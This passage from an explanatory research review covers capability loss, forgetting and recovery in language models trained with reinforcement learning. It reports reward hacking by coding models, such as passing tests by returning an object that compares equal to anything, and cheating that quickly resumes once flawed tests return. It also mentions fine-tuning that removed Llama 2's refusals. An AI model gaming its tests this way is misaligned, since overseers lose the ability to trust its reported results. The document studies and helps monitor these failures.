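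The clearest demonstration comes from small networks that play games and control simulated robots. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train agents on six Atari games and on four robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, running each robot task with two types of unit. Feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. The collapse came sooner when agents made more updates on each batch of experience.

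A collapsed agent had high entropy, the opposite of what happens in language models. Nearly all the units in its last hidden layer were inactive, so it chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. It also could not recover. In tests, the network's ability to learn an unrelated target deteriorated sharply around the time of the collapse.

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent sudden changes in an agent's behaviour, but it applies to each situation separately. Suppose an agent presses "left" half the time in two situations, X and Y. Clipping should keep either probability from rising above 60% in one batch. If only one unit in the network is still active, and it responds three times as strongly to Y as to X, an update that raises X's probability to 60% raises Y's to 77%. Clipping stops Y's own data from raising Y's probability further, but it can't stop X's data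 from doing so. A healthy network represents the two situations differently enough that updating on one has little effect on the other.

Moalla and colleagues got the most consistent improvement by penalising changes to the last hidden layer's inputs during each update. The collapse no longer occurred in the two games where they examined it most closely. Sharing layers between the agent and the network that forecasts its reward helped in games with frequent rewards, but caused a collapse in a game with rare rewards.

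The networks were small and lacked features that language models have, such as normalisation layers, which keep the activity of units within a standard range. Klein and colleagues conclude that general techniques like these often preserve plasticity better than methods designed to do so.

Work on control agents shows the same link over longer runs. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), inactive units accumulated faster after 200 to 300 million steps, just as performance declined. Partly resetting little-used units kept the number of inactive units almost flat. But inactive units can't be the whole explanation, because in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), resets kept them near zero and the networks still lost rank by another measure on some tasks.

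### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters to predict text in eight languages, one after another, for many rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Training on the other languages helped larger models learn Vietnamese faster at first, but eventually models of every size learned it more slowly.

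Larger models lasted longer. The number of language blocks before the decline, each with 5 billion tokens, followed

T = 0.000013 × parameters^0.83.

A model twice the size can therefore train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts that the decline would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though both models are much larger than any tested. The decline also appeared in three small models that saw all eight languages mixed together, so it doesn't require an abrupt change of task. None of these experiments used a reward. The effect was small compared with the collapse in games, and the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse even though its share of inactive units stopped rising.

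Heavy fine-tuning can make a model harder to improve with later reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate mathematics solutions and compared it after 2 and 32 passes through the data.

| Measure | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Pass@1 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Pass@k | 30.5% | 27.0% |

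A developer choosing by pass@1 would pick the model trained for 32 passes, but that model improved much less under reinforcement learning. Averaging its weights with the original model's and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence restored much of the lost improvement.

A model can also get stuck because it has too few successes to learn from. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered, even though the training method was designed to preserve entropy. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt then failed, so GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce. The network may still have been able to learn from correct answers if it had been given some.

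Other tests found no serious loss of plasticity. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on three tasks in turn, for 20 passes each, and later tasks became only mildly harder to learn. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models built on pretrained language and vision models kept learning well when trained on one task after another with reinforcement learning. This is the closest of these tests to reward training in a language model. The paper suggests that a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information per attempt that each task needs only small changes to the network.

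### What an inaccurate reward adds

Yue and colleagues' models were rewarded for correct answers, and Moalla and colleagues' agents were rewarded with the game's own score. Variety and the ability to keep learning can therefore both decline even when the reward contains no error.

Training can change how varied a model's outputs are even when the reward carries no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded answers at random and found that the clipping settings still moved entropy up or down. A fall in entropy under a flawed reward may therefore come from the training method rather than the reward.

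The same narrowing can do much more harm when the proxy is wrong, because the model can lose its only correct solution. With an accurate reward, it mostly loses spare ones. Suppose that in the table of fixes, A is a cheat that the tests accept and B is the only proper fix. The rule uses only the reward, so the numbers don't change and the proper fix still ends at 4%. With an accurate reward, the cheat would earn nothing and the proper fix would rise from 10% to 99%.

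None of these experiments compares how accurate and flawed rewards affect plasticity. Moalla and colleagues came closest when they hid 90% of the rewards in a game where sharing layers had helped, and sharing them then became harmful. The remaining rewards were still correct, so this shows an effect of scarce feedback more than of wrong feedback.

Correcting a proxy could also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks stay plastic much longer when their task changes gradually than when it changes abruptly. Closing a loophole halfway through a run abruptly changes which behaviour is rewarded, so a single late repair might cause a small loss of plasticity, though leaving the loophole open could cause a far larger loss of skill.

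## Whether the skill is gone or only unused

One of Rahman and colleagues' collapsed models worked out that the answer was 68.4 grams and then replied "0". It could still do the calculation, although a benchmark would have marked it wrong. A low score can have other causes. If the coding model no longer fixes time-zone bugs, training may have erased what it knew about them. The knowledge may still be stored in the weights, but in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach. Or the model may reach it easily, and explain time zones correctly when asked, but still hard-code the expected output.

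Erased and unreachable knowledge both count as capability loss, unlike unused knowledge, because the model fails even with a good prompt and no shortcut available. Unreachable knowledge may take very little effort to restore, though, so developers benefit from knowing which of the three they are dealing with.

### Five tests

The tests below are ordered from least to most invasive. Later tests can uncover skills that earlier ones miss, but they change the model more, so a success is weaker evidence of what the model could do before the test.

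| Test | If the skill returns | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | The model had the skill and wasn't using it | Another prompt might still work |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The skill was probably there, unless the examples taught it | A misunderstood request is unlikely to be the cause |
| Closing the loophole | The model could do the task and was cheating | The model may have lost the skill, or may still be looking for the loophole |
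| Brief retraining, compared with a model that never had the skill | If it beats the comparison model, some of the skill was still stored | If it does no better, little usable skill was left |
| Repairing the weights | The damage can be separated from what training taught | The skill may be gone, or the repair may have been the wrong one |

If clarifying the prompt or closing a loophole restores performance, the trained model still has the skill, because neither changes the weights. Worked examples are more ambiguous because they can also teach the skill. Five translated sentences show the model what the user wants, but five repaired time-zone bugs might teach it how to fix such bugs.

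Retraining has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the coding model's translation score fell from 60 to 20, and practice on 100 sentences raises it to 50. If a similar model that never scored above 20 also reaches 50 with the same practice, the practice alone explains the gain. If that model only reaches 25, the coding model still had most of its original skill before the practice.

### Forgetting that brief retraining undid

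In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it a first task, answering questions about them. The second task was to answer questions about 20,000 people the model had never seen.

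Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the second. Zheng and colleagues then took saved versions of the model, retrained each for one pass on half of the first task's data, and tested it on the other half. The data describes invented people, and one person's birthday gives no clue to anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts in the other half should have scored close to zero.

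With retraining, versions from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. The version from the end of the second task recovered to 96%, from about 20% without retraining. The retrained versions were also graded more strictly, on the whole answer rather than only the first token.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They treat performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question, and they argue that the early training steps on the second task undid the alignment. A product would describe the result better than a sum, since a model with nearly all of its knowledge but little alignment scored 10%.

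Another of their experiments is less convincing. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, Llama 2 went from resisting 100% of harmful requests to resisting 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised the figure to about 99%. But refusing is a simple habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. A fair test would give the same ten refusal examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

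Bug fixing also needs a comparison model, because training on half the bugs should make a model better at fixing the other half whether or not it was ever good at it.

### Retraining with a proper comparison

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) built that comparison into the training history. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on invented facts under three conditions. The model saw the correct answer for some facts, a wrong answer for others, and for the rest the same names and possible answers but never the link between them. Across runs, each fact appeared in all three conditions. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones.

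During retraining, the odds of the right answer grew about 19% more for facts the model had once learned than for facts whose answer it had never seen, averaged over several checks in the first 16 updates. The difference had nearly disappeared after that. Restoring a learned fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a completely new one. Facts with a wrong answer in their history had no such advantage, so practice at answering the question can't explain the faster relearning.

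The saving is real but small, and the forgetting was incomplete. When retraining began, the learned facts still had odds about 50% higher than the comparison facts, although the saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this. A harsher procedure pushed both groups down to chance, but it also wrecked the model's ability to predict text. Zhou left it out because two groups of facts can look equal in a broken model for reasons unrelated to memory. A retraining test on a badly collapsed model would have the same problem.

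*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) had earlier found a similar advantage for a skill. Models that had lost the ability to produce stories with a twist relearned it from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended up better at it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) ran the same kind of test on speech models retrained on a language they had forgotten, and swapped layers between models to find which layers the advantage came from.

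### How access can fail before knowledge does

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose many facts quickly and still recover them. In their account, forgetting combines a loss of access shared by all the old facts, which training can reverse, with a slow erosion of individual facts.

Suppose a model has learned that a certain person comes from Boston, and is then trained on facts about new people who all come from European cities. The easiest thing to learn is what the new facts have in common, so training first makes European cities more likely answers. Questions about hometowns are similar, so this change also affects answers about people the model learned about earlier. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers, and the model gives the one with the highest score.

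| Stage | Boston | Denver | Oslo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 5 | 3 | 2 | Boston |
| Early in training | 5 | 3 | 6 | Oslo |
| Early, with the common change removed | 5 | 3 | 2 | Boston |
| Much later, with the common change removed | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | Denver |

Early in training, the model gives the wrong answer but still ranks Boston above Denver, so it retains the fact. Much later, changes specific to this fact have gradually erased it, and removing the change shared with other facts no longer helps.

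In some of Palit and colleagues' experiments, the model partly recovered the old facts while training on new facts alone. The explanation involves normalisation, a step in the network that fixes the overall size of its internal activity. Because that size is fixed, a large change shared across facts leaves less room for the activity that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the model is still getting the new facts wrong, but once it has learned them individually, the shared change interferes with them, so training shrinks it and the old facts partly return.

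Palit and colleagues tested the account in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, using a set of facts it already knew. They trained it in one run on invented people with randomly chosen companies, cities, countries and languages, and in another on real products whose makers it didn't know. The model forgot many of the old facts in both runs, but recovered them only in the run with invented people. A product gives a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the common change stays useful and training never undoes it.

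They then edited the weights. Training changes each of the network's tables of weights, and singular value decomposition splits each table of changes into simple patterns, or directions, ordered by strength. Removing only the strongest direction from each table restored most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size restored nothing.

The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the new facts were partly learned, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew the same share of new ones, so the edit did more than undo some of the training. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from one small pretrained model and short factual answers.

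### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how far apart the two kinds of forgetting can be. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that left out some of its rules. In the main experiment, the share of the omitted rules in the models' output quickly fell from about half to almost zero.

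When a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still interpret it and use it to predict what came next. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss to random noise in the updates, which slowly moves the weights even after the model's behaviour has stopped changing. A model trained on two languages and then on only one showed a similar gap.

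The time until the behaviour disappears is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time until the underlying representation decays is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. A developer who halves it and trains for twice as many steps should get about the same change in behaviour while using half as large a share of the time before lasting damage to the representation. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values also delayed or prevented the decay.

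### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a repair that needs no data or retraining. They fine-tuned two small models separately on each of seven tasks and tested the resulting 14 models on nine unrelated benchmarks. In the worst case, a Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school mathematics.

Their method, DG-Hard, also splits the change in each table of weights into directions, but it keeps the strong ones and deletes the weak ones. For a square table, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths are 9, 5, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the median is 1, so DG-Hard keeps the first two. The assumption is that a few strong directions carry the new task and the rest are mostly noise from training. In the mathematics example, DG-Hard undid about 88% of the damage, which would bring the score back to about 82%.

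Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest direction, which DG-Hard would keep. The two methods may repair different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues undid a sudden common change, while DG-Hard removes what looks like accumulated noise, which is closer to the slow drift that Luo and colleagues describe. If so, the right repair depends on the kind of forgetting, and a developer who picks the wrong one could remove the new skill and leave the damage.

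Abro and Tahir also warn that a simple recovery score can reward a method for undoing the training. They measure the damage undone as

(repaired score − trained score) ÷ (starting score − trained score).

Suppose training raised the coding model's bug-fixing score from 30 to 60 and lowered its translation score from 60 to 20. Reverting to the original model brings translation back to 60, which counts as 100% recovery, but it also returns bug fixing to 30.

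They therefore give each repair two scores. One measures how much it keeps of the improvements that training brought on other benchmarks, and the other measures how much it keeps of the trained model's score on the task it was trained for. The first row below follows from the definitions, and the other rows are averages from their experiments.

| Method | Damage undone | Improvements elsewhere kept | Trained task kept |
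|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the starting model | 100% | 0% | Loses whatever training added |
| FAPM (reverses most individual weight changes) | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Averaging the starting and trained weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |

A developer who looked only at how much damage each method undid would prefer FAPM to DG-Hard, even though the benchmarks that had improved ended up slightly below where they started under FAPM.

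The same problem makes weight repair weak evidence that a skill survived. The repair uses the starting model, which certainly has the skill, so it might bring back a skill that the trained model had completely lost. Palit and colleagues' comparison with a random direction helps, because it shows that undoing an arbitrary change of the same size isn't enough to restore the skill.

### After training on a faulty reward

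All of these experiments trained models on fixed text, with no reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closest to testing recovery after reward hacking. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Performance on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as cheating became dominant.

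At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of its attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied it and trained the copy on the accurate reward. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The share of solutions that passed both sets of tests rose back towards 49%.

The exploit's effect on the model's programming ability was reversible. But this doesn't show that the model had kept the skill, because the accurate reward may have taught it again. The original run had needed only about 100 steps to reach its peak. There was also no comparison model that had never learned to solve the problems, and the copy came from a point before cheating reached its maximum of about 65%.

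Another result suggests that much of the skill survived. Beigi and colleagues cut a model's cheating rate by 26 percentage points by editing its internal activity. Its accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator to exploit was 61% before the edit and 59% after it. So a model that cheated at least a quarter of the time could still solve most of these problems. Finding out whether it had become worse at them would require running the same test on the starting model.

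The model also kept the ability to cheat after it stopped using it. After 80 steps on the accurate reward, Beigi and colleagues switched the copy back to the flawed tests, and within 22 steps it was cheating in 25% of attempts, a rate the original model had taken 164 steps to reach. Part of that difference may come from the copy's extra programming practice, but its ability to recognise and explain the loopholes had hardly changed during training on the accurate reward. A low rate of cheating after a repair is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the ability to cheat.

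Khalifa and colleagues applied the penalties in their arithmetic puzzles from the start of reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the skill was gone or only unused. No recovery test seems to have been published for models that collapsed under self-generated rewards.

*Co-rewarding* compared models before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Models trained on their own confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained by majority vote did about as well on both as before. The majority-vote collapse therefore seems to leave most of the network working, which makes those models good candidates for recovery.

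For a convincing test, researchers could teach an invented skill, such as the made-up algebra that Wang, Li and colleagues used, to some copies of a model and not to others. They could then train all the copies by majority vote until they collapse, and compare how quickly the two groups learn the skill in retraining. The retraining should use worked solutions, because GRPO can't teach a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

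Until someone runs such a test, we can only reason from the supervised results. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that reinforcement learning with an accurate reward disturbs other skills less than imitation does, so it probably erases less too. An exploit that works on every problem is an extreme case of something that all the training examples share. If Palit and colleagues' mechanism applies, the exploit would produce a large common change that hides the real skill. As with the products and their makers, the change would stay useful, so training would never remove it.

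The common bias that Ding blames for majority-vote collapse looks similar. Removing it from a small network prevented collapse, but that doesn't show whether removing it after collapse would restore the lost accuracy.

If a skill drops suddenly after an exploit takes over, I think it is more likely unused than gone, but the argument for this gets weaker the longer training continues. Luo and colleagues' models kept losing knowledge long after their behaviour had settled. Fixing a bug also takes many dependent steps, so a small loss of skill at each step could make the whole fix fail. If a fix takes ten steps and the success rate of each falls from 98% to 90%, the chance of completing it falls from 82% to 35%.

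### Does it matter to the user?

Someone who uses the finished coding model can reword the request, add a worked example or withhold the tests. If one of these works, the difference between unused and lost skill matters, because the user can get the skill back without help. If none works, the difference doesn't matter to the user, who gets the same wrong answer about time zones either way.

A developer may be able to restore a hidden skill with a short round of retraining, but recovering an erased one may mean returning to an earlier version and losing what training added. Hidden skills can also return without anyone trying to fix them. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded during later training. A user of a regularly updated model could therefore see a skill disappear in one version and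 return in the next.

The distinction matters most when someone wanted to remove the skill. If a company trains a model not to use a dangerous ability and then releases the weights, users can retrain the model, and a few examples may be enough to bring back an ability that was only hidden.

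## Detecting capability loss before it becomes severe

A skill is usually easier to recover when it has just started to decline than after thousands more updates have weakened it, so it helps to detect the loss during training. The average training reward is a poor way to do this. It covers only the trained task, so it doesn't change if the coding model gets worse at French. It can even rise while the model properly fixes fewer bugs, if the reward from cheating more than makes up the difference.

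Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book of small-budget experiments, describes a search agent whose reward was the sum of one part for a correct answer and four for good habits, such as supporting the answer with retrieved text and not repeating searches. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. A 7-point drop in accuracy lowers the reward by roughly 0.07, which slightly better habits can offset.

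A developer who tests only short answers could also miss a loss in the subject the model was trained on. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, and its first-try accuracy on 30 problems like the training ones rose by 2.1 points. But in the mode where the model reasons at length before answering, its accuracy on AIME competition problems fell from 45.8% to 22.2%.

### A monitoring procedure

For the coding model, a company could proceed as follows:

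1. Choose a held-out suite before training and freeze it, including the prompts, the sampling settings and the code that extracts answers.
2. Score the starting model on the whole suite several times, to learn how much its answers vary by chance.
3. Save a checkpoint (a full copy of the model) every 100 steps, say, and run the suite on each one.
4. At each checkpoint, also test bug fixing with the known loopholes closed. The model can't read or edit the tests, and the prompt tells it so and asks for a general repair.
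5. Write down in advance which results will trigger which action.

The test set-up needs to stay the same throughout a run. Verma tested the same version of the search agent twice, each time with 500 questions per dataset, and got average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The two tests differed in some detail of the set-up that Verma could not identify. If a difference like this were introduced halfway through a run, it would look like a serious loss of capability.

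The fourth step covers only the loopholes the company knows about. If the model has found another, its score on these bugs can stay high while its real skill falls, so a person should read a sample of the fixes at each checkpoint.

The schedule limits how quickly the company can react. A loss that begins just after one checkpoint goes undetected for almost 100 steps, and the company won't respond for almost 200 if it waits for a second bad result. Testing more often costs more, which is the main reason to watch the signals described below, which are cheaper to measure.

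### What to put in the suite

CapTrack, the test suite Thede and colleagues used to measure forgetting, sorts its tests into three categories. The last column applies these categories to the coding model.

| Category | What it measures | Examples in CapTrack | A test for the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | What the model can do when well prompted | Knowledge, reasoning, reading, reworded questions, other languages | Translating a paragraph |
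| Will | What the model does by default | Refusing, leaving things out, hedging, writing at length | Explaining a program with no length specified |
| How | How reliably the model carries out instructions | Output formats, tool use, long conversations, citations | Returning a fix in the required file format |

Only a fall in the first category is capability loss as defined earlier, but the other two help explain such a fall. If arithmetic scores and the share of answers in a readable format both drop by 10 points, the format is the first thing to check.

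The suite doesn't have to be enormous. Thede and colleagues drew on 28 existing benchmarks, cut the large ones down to reach a total of about 19,300 test items, and ran everything three times. A language model scores 14 of their 52 measures. When they compared 10 judge models, the measured changes typically varied by only about 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that random disagreement between judges is small, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

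### Telling a small loss from noise

Suppose the suite has 1,000 questions and the coding model's score falls from 70% to 67%. A different set of 1,000 similar questions would have given slightly different scores. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical variation by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 1,000) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. The drop is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven.

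But both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the company can compare them question by question:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before training | 30 | 270 |

The 910 questions with the same result both times give no sign of a change in either direction. If training had made no difference, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, divides the imbalance by its typical size under chance:

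(60 − 30) ÷ √(60 + 30) = 3.2.

Chance would produce a result this extreme only about once in 600 tests. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Its result also depends on how many answers changed. If 160 answers had changed from right to wrong and 130 from wrong to right, the score would still have dropped by three points, but the test statistic would be only 1.8.

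The same table gives Harmon and colleagues' forgetting score, described earlier. It is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, here 6%, minus the share expected from lucky guesses. On questions with k options, that expected share is

(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

With four options, this is 0.30 ÷ 3 × 0.33, or 3.3%, which leaves a corrected forgetting score of 2.7%. By the same reasoning, 10 points of the original 70% were lucky guesses, so the model knew the answers to 60% of the questions and has forgotten roughly one in 22 of them.

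Under the formula, chance is expected to change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the correction doesn't change the net drop of three points. The correction helps estimate how much the model forgot, but the company doesn't need it to find out whether the model got worse.

In this example, the formula probably overcorrects, because it predicts 33 lucky flips from wrong to right when only 30 answers changed in that direction for any reason. Harmon and colleagues treat each guess as independent of the earlier one, but a model that picks the same wrong option every time produces fewer flips. The repeated scores from the second step of the procedure can be used to check the prediction. If two runs of the starting model differ on only 15 questions in each direction, 15 is a better estimate of the chance flips than 33.

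### Setting the thresholds

A drop can be almost certainly real and still too small to matter, so the company needs one threshold for confidence and another for size. Thede and colleagues measure size relative to the starting score. They call a fall of 1% to 5% minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic. Going from 70% to 67% is a relative fall of 4.3%, which is minor. The company might respond to a minor loss by testing more often, and pause the run only if the loss is at least moderate.

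A 1,000-question suite is too small to reliably detect the smallest declines in the minor band. A relative fall of 1% from a score of 70% is a net loss of seven correct answers. If 90 answers change, chance alone typically shifts the number of correct answers by nine or ten.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A run with 20 checkpoints and 10 benchmarks involves 200 comparisons. If the company reacts to every drop of two standard errors, it should expect four or five false alarms in a run with no real loss. Raising the threshold to 3.2 standard errors reduces this to about one false alarm in seven such runs. False alarms tend to cluster because every checkpoint is compared with the same starting score. If the starting model was lucky on one benchmark, all later checkpoints will look worse on it. Retesting the starting model and the checkpoint on fresh questions is a good way to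 check whether a drop is real.

Even a convincing drop in scores does not show that the proxy caused it. Testing that requires a comparison with runs trained on an accurate reward, and two runs can end differently by chance. Verma found that scores from otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five would take 16 runs with each reward, and a difference of 3 points would take 44. The company needs only a tiny fraction of those resources to establish that this particular model got worse.

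### Cheaper signals between tests

The training software already computes several numbers that can be signs of trouble between checkpoints. In this table, the gradient is the parameter change computed from a batch of attempts.

| Signal | Possible warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | The answers are becoming nearly identical | Healthy runs also lose entropy, and a model can cheat in varied ways |
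| Spread of rewards within a group | The attempts no longer differ, so there is nothing to learn | Mastering every problem looks the same as cheating on every problem |
| KL divergence from the starting model | The model is suddenly moving away | The distance doesn't measure damage, and usually covers only the training prompts |
| Gradient size | Spikes can precede instability | Steady learning of a bad habit looks normal |
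| Answer length | The model is padding its answers or barely answering | A skill can disappear while the length stays the same |
| Gap between the proxy and a stronger judge | The proxy reward is rising while the judge's score stalls | The judge may have the same blind spots, and scores only the trained task |

These signals can easily mislead, and entropy is an example. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps. Yet this rule would have stopped one of the book's best runs, in which entropy was between 0.05 and 0.08 while the score on held-out problems was still climbing. Normal levels also vary widely. The search agent whose entropy collapsed had started below 0.2, while a family of larger models in the same book could sustain entropies of 2.7 to 3.8.

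Combining signals helps avoid false alarms. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent that can use its tools more than 75 times in one task, so one overconfident choice early on can determine the rest of the search. The paper counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the fall is sustained and the reward has also stopped improving. This avoids interrupting a model that is becoming more certain because it is becoming more accurate, but it would also miss a model that is still earning more reward by cheating.

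The spread of rewards has a similar weakness. With pass-or-fail scoring, a success rate of p and g attempts per problem, the expected variance within a group of attempts is p(1 − p)(g − 1) ÷ g. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this formula to explain why learning stalls. With eight attempts, the variance is 0.22 when the success rate is 50%, and 0.04 when it is either 95% or 5%. The average reward distinguishes the last two cases, but neither the average nor the variance distinguishes honest passes from cheats.

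A tiny gradient isn't always a problem. One of Verma's models, with 32 billion parameters, had a loss of exactly zero on 70% of its training steps but learned steadily from the other 30%.

All six signals normally come from the training prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the model does on translation or general knowledge. Verma partly fills this gap by measuring KL divergence on a fixed batch of neutral text every 25 to 50 steps. This and several other internal measurements together added about 9% to the cost of a run. The experiments on forgetting showed that KL divergence is too imprecise to replace the held-out suite, but a sudden jump on neutral text is a good reason to run the suite early.

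### How much warning do they give?

Verma's book, published in July 2026, reports that entropy, reward spread, KL divergence, gradient size and formatting errors give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The relevant chapter offers starting thresholds but shows no runs from which the range was calculated.

The rest of the book suggests that the warning time can be shorter. In four failed runs of the search agent, the number of searches per task rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. When Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs in real software projects, the model's entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 within about 30 training steps, and its answers shrank to around four tokens. This evidence all comes from one author's experiments on one or a few graphics processors. Verma also lists automatically detecting when reward and accuracy diverge as an unsolved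 problem.

A warning that the reward is about to collapse may also come too late to prevent capability loss. The search agent with the five-part reward didn't collapse until step 1,302, but it was already much less accurate by step 1,000. A warning 100 steps before the collapse would have come at least 200 steps after that loss of accuracy.

### Classifying forgetting during training

Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes a way to tell during training whether a model that gets worse at an old task has lost the skill or still has it but fails to use it. The method compares the network's internal activity on the old task before and after the new training. If the activity has changed by more than 0.3 on the paper's scale, the method classifies the forgetting as true. If the activity is still similar but the first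 token of the answer no longer fits the old task, it classifies the forgetting as spurious.

Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a wrong start can spoil an answer the model could otherwise have given. With ordinary training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.85 for fit with its task at the first token, 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth. Wang argues that new training can easily disrupt this fit, and that a little retraining can restore it, because it depends so heavily on the opening tokens.

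Wang reports that the method correctly identified the type of forgetting 86.2% to 90.6% of the time in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. That could still leave many false alarms. If the method is right 90% of the time for both types, and 10 of 100 drops are true losses, it would flag nine of the true losses and nine of the 90 spurious ones, so half of its alarms would be false. The models in these tests also had no reward to exploit, as they learned a series of tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The method therefore can't yet replace a recovery test on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

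### Predicting trouble before the run

The simplest check before the full run begins uses the starting model's success rate. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts at a problem if they all fail. With eight attempts per problem, this happens half the time when the success rate is 8.3%, because 0.917⁸ ≈ 0.5. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* uses 8.3% as a danger threshold. With 64 attempts, the threshold would be 1.1%.

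One model in the paper, fine-tuned for 5.8 passes through its data, was just above the 8.3% line after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, with 8.5% of first tries correct. By step 200, only 2.0% were correct, and its pass@10 had dropped from 52.7% to 17.6%. The paper's DeepSeek models started above 35% and stayed far above the line. The average can make a model look safer than it is, though, because a model that solves a few easy problems every time and the rest never can average well above 8.3% while most of its groups are useless.

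The Model Collapse Step, a predictor from He et al., uses the majority-vote collapse described earlier. A developer trains a copy of each candidate model to match the majority vote among its own answers, which requires no answer key, and counts the steps until the copy collapses. He et al. found that models whose copies take longer to collapse gain more from training on true answers. The developer then discards the copies and trains the best candidate from its original weights.

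The candidates need identical settings, because the settings also affect how soon a model collapses. The count was not designed to predict which other skills the model will lose or whether it will find a loophole.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when cheating will take over a coding run. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. Their simulator leaves out the network and tracks only three probabilities for each training problem: a correct solution, a cheat, or some other result. At each simulated step, it does the following:

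1. It draws as many attempts as the planned run would make on each problem in the batch.
2. It compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO would.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, because learning to cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others.

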